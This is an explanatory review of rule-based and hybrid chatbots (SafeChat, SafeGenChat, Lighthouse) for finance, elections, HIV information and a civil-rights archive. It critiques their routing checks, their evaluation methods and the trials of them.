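A change of dialect might affect SafeFinance more than a change of name. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard some questions in African American Vernacular English. Bard gave a reasonable response, but ChatGPT didn't understand until they repeated the question. They don't report testing SafeFinance this way. If its training questions are mostly in standard English, speakers of other dialects could get more wrong matches or refusals, even though the stored answers are the same for everyone.

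The choice of sources can also favor some people over others. One of the four test questions was about the best type of card for a first-time user. A card company is an official source on its own products, but it also has an interest in selling them. If the approved answer contained a biased recommendation, a SafeChat chatbot would give it to every user.

Giving everyone the same answer may also be bad advice when their circumstances differ. In another part of the study, a user with a $2,800 credit line who already owed $2,000 asked whether to make a $1,000 purchase. Even after 5% cashback, the purchase would take the balance to $2,950, over the limit. Another user had a higher limit and $10,000 in the bank to pay the card off. The right answer depends on these figures, which a fixed FAQ answer can't take into account.

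Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 13 questions of this kind and reported errors only for the two LLM chatbots. ChatGPT, for example, multiplied 2,250 × 0.0006849 × 30 and got 46.90 instead of 46.23. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but personalization is a separate problem. *One Size Fits None* gave GPT-4o 1,000 invented client profiles and found that it relied on simple rules to recommend investments. Ideally, a financial chatbot would respond to a user's debts and income and ignore their name, but SafeFinance ignores all three.

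### Two trials outside the group

Researchers elsewhere have designed election-chatbot trials with the comparison groups that the South Carolina survey lacked. VIOLETS is a chatbot that answers questions from the websites of Maryland's election authorities. It is a RAG system in which GPT-4o-mini works from the seven most relevant passages. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* page describes a randomized trial with residents of Montgomery County during the November 2026 midterms. It has three groups:

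- **Chat:** people ask VIOLETS about voting and elections.
- **Search:** people look up official election information without the chatbot.
- **Control:** people answer questions unrelated to elections.

The difference between the search and control groups estimates the effect of the official information, and the difference between the chat and search groups estimates what the conversation adds. The researchers expect VIOLETS to increase trust in election officials, knowledge of procedures, confidence in the vote count and political engagement. They had published no results by early December 2026. Positive results would not carry over directly to SafeChat, because it doesn't compose its answers.

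*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 election. "Prebunking" means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it. GPT-4o wrote the refutations, which people either read as an article or discussed with a chatbot. A comparison group got material on other subjects in the same two formats. Everyone then read real articles that spread election rumors and rated their agreement with the rumors from 0 to 10.

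With the article and chatbot formats combined, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points in a follow-up survey after the election. It also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, but that effect had faded by the follow-up. The article reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the chatbot did, although the chatbot had a larger estimated effect on election confidence.

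This doesn't establish that the formats are equally effective, because the researchers assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot format and only 624 to the article format. If people's answers varied equally in both, the margin of error on the difference between formats would be about 0.33 points, roughly as large as the effect of prebunking itself. Linegar and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could detect only large differences. Still, the trial gives no reason to assume that presenting the same information in a conversation makes it more effective.

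### The plain FAQ page as a comparison

A comparison with plain text is especially important for SafeChat because the chatbot returns the same words that a reader would find on a page. ElectionBot-SC's 41 questions and answers total about 3,400 words. A web page could hold them under clear headings, and a voter could search it for "absentee" in a few seconds. The voter would also see neighboring questions, which might help someone who wasn't sure what to ask.

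The chatbot could still serve voters better than a list. It might find the right answer for a voter who doesn't know the official term, and it can read that answer aloud to someone with poor eyesight. But it can also return the wrong answer, a risk voters avoid by choosing from the list themselves. Nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

Muppasani and colleagues proposed a related trial in 2022. One group would use the chatbot, and the other would use a control version that sent the web page containing the answer. If the chatbot's feedback scores were lower than the control's, they wrote, there would be "no justified need for the chatbot". The idea was sensible, but the standard is too easy to meet. A chatbot that only matched the control's scores would pass, even though it is hard to justify when a web page is cheaper to maintain. The control version would also choose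 the page for the user, so the trial wouldn't test whether people can find answers on their own. Feedback scores would again measure perceived accuracy.

A better trial would randomly give voters either ElectionBot-SC or a page with the same 41 answers, then ask them to solve problems with known solutions, such as working out whether a particular person can still register. The researchers could count correct answers, wrong answers and people who gave up, and time each person. They would need to include some problems that the 41 answers don't cover, because the 2024 survey suggests that the chatbot performs worst on these.

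A third group could use a current general-purpose chatbot, since many voters would turn to one anyway. In a 2026 Pew survey, about half of US adults reported using AI chatbots, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

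## Adding a language model for HIV information and historical archives

SafeChat can answer only the questions that somebody anticipated, and some of ElectionBot-SC's users asked for better handling of general questions. In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues listed as a next step a hybrid system that would choose between an LLM and stored answers based on the risk of the situation.

Aydin and colleagues published the first such design, SafeGenChat, in May 2026. It sends some questions to SafeChat and others to an LLM. Only SafeChat's replies come from the approved list, so the hybrid gives up the guarantee that Srivastava wanted for elections. How much control remains depends on how the system routes each question.

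### Fast and slow solvers

SafeGenChat takes its structure from SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), which Srivastava developed with researchers at IBM and several universities. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition (System-1) and deliberate reasoning (System-2). In SOFAI, a fast solver proposes a solution from past experience. A "metacognitive" module then decides whether to accept it or run a slower solver.

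This has worked well on puzzles. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested SOFAI on finding routes through grids, with penalties for forbidden cells and moves. The slow solver alone took 236 milliseconds per route and scored −208 on average. With the best of five fast solvers, SOFAI took 70 milliseconds and scored −122. On a more cautious setting, SOFAI used the slow solver more often and averaged 0.94 violations per route, down from 1.75.

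Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, used SOFAI for problems such as stacking blocks, where a program can check a plan's correctness, measured as the share of goals it reaches. Their best version solved 671 of 700 block problems, compared with 586 for a standard planner. They counted a problem as solved if the plan reached at least half the goals, which would be a poor standard for medical advice.

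In SafeGenChat, System-1 is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, and System-2 is SafeChat. The names fit loosely, because SafeChat looks up answers and does no reasoning. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another SOFAI variant, in which System-2 is a reasoning model that can work on new problems. If SafeGenChat rejects the LLM's answer to a question that nobody anticipated, it falls back on SafeChat, which has no answer to that question.

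### Four decisions about each question

The LLM drafts an answer to every question. SafeGenChat then runs up to four checks, and if the draft fails one of them, SafeChat replies instead. Aydin and colleagues built an HIV chatbot, HIVBot-SGC, with the thresholds T1 = 15, T2 = 0.5, T3 = 0.6 and T4 = 0.8. The checks do not follow the numbering:

1. **Risk bypass.** If the estimated risk of the question is above T4 (0.8), SafeChat replies, whatever the LLM wrote.
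2. **Warm-up.** SafeChat handles every question until it has answered at least T1 (15). This gives the system some approved answers to compare with the LLM's.
3. **Confidence and risk.** The system combines the LLM's confidence in its draft, the correctness of its past answers, and the risk of the question and draft together. The combined score must be above T2 (0.5).
4. **Reference answer.** If the system has an approved answer to compare with, the draft's similarity to it must be above T3 (0.6). If it has none, it accepts the draft.

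Fabiano and colleagues' planner multiplied confidence by average past correctness, so a confidence of 0.8 and a past correctness of 0.75 would give 0.6. SafeGenChat also includes risk in its combined score, but the paper doesn't give the formula.

Confidence comes from the probabilities the LLM assigned to its own words:

confidence = (1/*L*) × Σ log *P*(*w<sub>t</sub>* | the question and the preceding words)

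Here *L* is the length of the answer and *w<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th word or part of a word. The score is high when the LLM gave each word a high probability, which can also happen when it repeats a common misconception. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is poorly calibrated for answering questions. They chose it because it is simple and easy to add.

The table traces two questions through the checks. The questions and all the scores are invented.

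| Check | "Can I get HIV from sharing a cup?" | "Will I die if I stop my medication?" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the question (limit 0.8) | 0.3: continue | 0.9: send to SafeChat |
| Questions SafeChat has answered (at least 15) | 20: continue | Not reached |
| Combined score (above 0.5) | 0.6: continue | Not reached |
| Similarity to the approved answer (above 0.6) | 0.7: accept | Not reached |
| The user gets | The LLM's answer | A stored answer or a refusal |

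If the similarity for the cup question had been 0.5, the user would have gotten SafeChat's reply. A colored oval in the interface shows which system answered.

### Where the checks can fail

SafeGenChat estimates risk by checking messages for listed words. It rates messages containing "die" as an unacceptable risk, those containing "medication" as a high risk, and most others as a limited risk. The labels come from the EU's AI Act, which applies them to whole AI systems. According to the paper's summary, the Act treats AI used in healthcare as high-risk, so every question put to an HIV chatbot would arguably be high-risk.

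A word list can overestimate or underestimate a question's risk. "Does the virus die outside the body?" would go straight to SafeChat, although it is harmless. "I missed two weeks of pills, should I take extra?" would count as limited risk unless the designer had also listed "pills". Sending a harmless question to SafeChat loses some coverage, but treating a dangerous one as routine could let a small LLM give dosing advice.

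The warm-up has a similar gap. As described, it counts the questions SafeChat has answered but not the topics they covered, so fifteen questions about transmission would let the LLM start answering questions about treatment.

The comparison with a reference answer measures something other than correctness. A small model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the system computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

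similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. It mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same topic. "Start the drugs within 72 hours of exposure" and "Start the drugs within 7 days of exposure" would probably score well above 0.6, but someone who followed the second could start too late to prevent an infection.

SafeChat's reply serves as the reference for checking the LLM's draft, even when SafeChat has matched the wrong question. A correct draft could then fail the comparison, and the user would get the wrong stored answer.

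The last check is also missing when SafeChat has no approved answer, which is when it would be most useful, since the system could simply show an approved answer if it had one. Instead, the system relies on the LLM's record on other questions, assumes that the draft is correct, and sets correctness to 0.6, the value of T3. Aydin and colleagues describe this default as part of how they calculate past correctness, so unchecked answers seem to count toward the LLM's record. Fabiano and colleagues' planner was stricter because it checked every fast solution against the goals before using it.

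### The HIV chatbot and a harm detector

HIVBot-SGC draws on 47 FAQ pairs from UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV and AIDS. SafeChat trains on all of them. The LLM receives the two pairs most similar to the user's question, along with the conversation so far.

Aydin and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave extensive user evaluation to future work. They don't report how accurate the chatbot's answers are or how often it sends a question to the right system. They write that designers must calibrate the thresholds for each subject, but don't explain how they chose the four values for HIV.

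They did test whether a ready-made harm detector could assess risk in this subject. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of IBM models that flag categories such as violence, sexual content and "unethical behavior", meaning actions that violate moral or legal standards. The training data included 7,000 exchanges, each labeled safe or unsafe by three people. The harm categories cover dangerous or offensive content, so they don't test whether medical information is correct.

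Aydin and colleagues ran Granite Guardian on each UNAIDS question alone and then on the question with its answer:

| Question alone | Question with answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 43 |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 1 |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 2 |
| Flagged | Flagged | 1 |

The detector flagged three of the 47 full pairs, so 44 passed (93.6%). The paper gives that percentage as 43 of 47, but 43 is the number that passed both with and without the answer.

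The researchers assumed that all 47 pairs were safe, so the test could measure only false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. The researchers would have needed to include harmful answers about HIV to learn whether Granite Guardian catches them.

One of the flagged questions asks whether two people with HIV can safely have unprotected sex exclusively with each other. Granite Guardian labeled it harmful, sexual and unethical, although it is an ordinary question for a patient to ask. Aydin and colleagues concluded that using the detector "naively" in specialized subjects may not be viable.

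The UNAIDS answer to this question has a different problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. It tells readers to follow most of the advice "given in question 11", another entry on the web page that a chatbot user would not see. SafeChat would return the approved text unchanged, so the user would not get that advice. An LLM with both entries in its input could spell the advice out, so a hybrid could be more useful here than a fixed list.

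Granite Guardian can also check whether the source text supports an answer's claims (groundedness). Aydin and colleagues didn't report testing this. It might suit SafeGenChat better than the harm categories, because it would compare the LLM's claims with the UNAIDS text, while cosine similarity compares little more than the subject matter.

### Lighthouse and the McCray papers

In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe the group's second hybrid, an assistant for the University of South Carolina's civil rights archives. They started with the papers of John Henry McCray, a newspaper publisher who co-founded the Progressive Democratic Party in 1944 to increase Black political participation.

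The collection came with 19,329 machine-made transcripts, many of them full of errors because the originals were handwritten. In pilot tests, newer AI models produced fluent and mostly accurate transcripts but were less reliable with the names of people, organizations and places. The researchers preferred losing information to inventing it, so they cleaned up the old transcripts instead of replacing them.

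They describe the design problem as a trade-off between trust and coverage. Experts can write or review answers and attach sources, but only for questions they anticipate. The archive may contain evidence on many more questions, but nobody has vetted the answers an LLM would generate from it. Lighthouse is meant to use an expert's answer where one exists and turn to the archive otherwise.

Expert answers are harder to write for history than for voting rules, because historians may disagree even when they know the same facts. The researchers therefore used five experts for questions without a single factual answer. Three history graduate students answered independently, a history scholar combined their answers, and another expert rated the result for accuracy, comprehensiveness and readability.

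One question was whether McCray needed to organize the Progressive Democratic Party. One student's short answer was "Yes" and another's was "Not necessary, but effective." The combined version said yes with a brief reason and left out the disagreement. The evaluator gave it 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness. A longer version got 5 and 4.

### Testing with questions the chatbot already knew

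The researchers tested five versions of Lighthouse on 50 objective questions about ten topics and 10 subjective questions about two of those topics. Only the subjective questions had reference answers from the five-expert process. The researchers used the short versions of these answers to reduce noise, although the evaluator had found the published example far too short to be useful.

They scored each answer by its similarity to the reference text, using six measures:

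- **Jaccard similarity:** 1 minus the Jaccard distance from the SafeFinance test.
- **ROUGE-L:** the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.
- **BLEU:** how many short phrases they share.
- **Levenshtein distance:** how many single-character edits would turn one into the other.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence:** how much their word frequencies differ.
- **BERTScore:** how similar a language model's representations of their words are.

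The versions ranked as follows:

| Version | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (SafeChat) | Best | High |
| Hybrid (SafeGenChat) | Second | High |
| LLM trained on the McCray papers and general questions | Third | Below the general-purpose LLM |
| General-purpose LLM | Below the McCray-trained LLM | Best of the LLM-only versions |
| LLM trained on general questions only | Below the McCray-trained LLM | Below the general-purpose LLM |

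The rule-based version had a decisive advantage because the researchers trained it on the same scenario questions they used in the test. Its lead shows that SafeChat can find stored answers, but not how it would handle new questions or even familiar ones in different words. The hybrid came second for the same reason, since it also contains SafeChat.

Two of the LLMs had the same training on how to give short answers, but only one had also trained on the McCray papers. That one did better on objective questions, which suggests that it learned something from the archive.

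The measures also favor answers that match the reference's style. If the reference answer is "1944", the usual similarity score based on Levenshtein distance would be 0.75 for the wrong answer "1945", because three of its four characters match, but only 0.10 for the correct sentence "John McCray cofounded the party in 1944". The general-purpose LLM often wrote several sentences where the reference had a few words, and Aydin and colleagues suggest that this explains its low scores on objective questions. They acknowledge that style can affect such results more than content does.

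All the LLMs in the test were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, far less capable than current general-purpose models. The hybrid used the general-purpose version, which had no special training on the McCray papers, and the paper describes no step in which the hybrid searches them. So the experiment didn't really test the plan of using the archive to answer questions the experts had missed.

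Tracing answers to their sources is another difficulty. In the paper's example conversation, the LLM gives an exact answer without sources, while SafeChat gives an expert-approved answer with citations. The researchers point out that historians will want to see the original documents, so an answer without a source is of limited use to them.

The researchers list two main limitations. They did not try more advanced methods that might do better, such as specialized retrieval for RAG or AI agents that search in several steps. The rule-based and hybrid versions also depend on questions that experts have already answered, so they "do not enable exploratory information retrieval". This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to help people explore an archive.

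The public version, on the University of South Carolina's Lighthouse site, is also fairly basic. Users choose a model from a menu, and the available models can't use earlier turns to interpret a follow-up question. After asking "Who was John H. McCray?", a user who wanted to know when he started his newspaper would have to repeat his name.

### A narrower job for the LLM

A hybrid chatbot can work without letting the LLM write answers. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a prototype in which formal rules, such as those in a law, determine which questions the chatbot can ask and what types of answer it accepts. The LLM lets people reply in their own words. It could misunderstand a reply, but the rules would still control the conversation. A limitation is that the chatbot can deal only with matters that somebody has turned into rules.

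SafeChat could use an LLM in a similar way, to choose among stored answers. For the HIV chatbot, a current model could match the user's question to one of the 47 UNAIDS answers or to none of them. This might reduce wrong matches, and every answer would still be approved text with a source. Users would still get no answer to questions UNAIDS hadn't covered.
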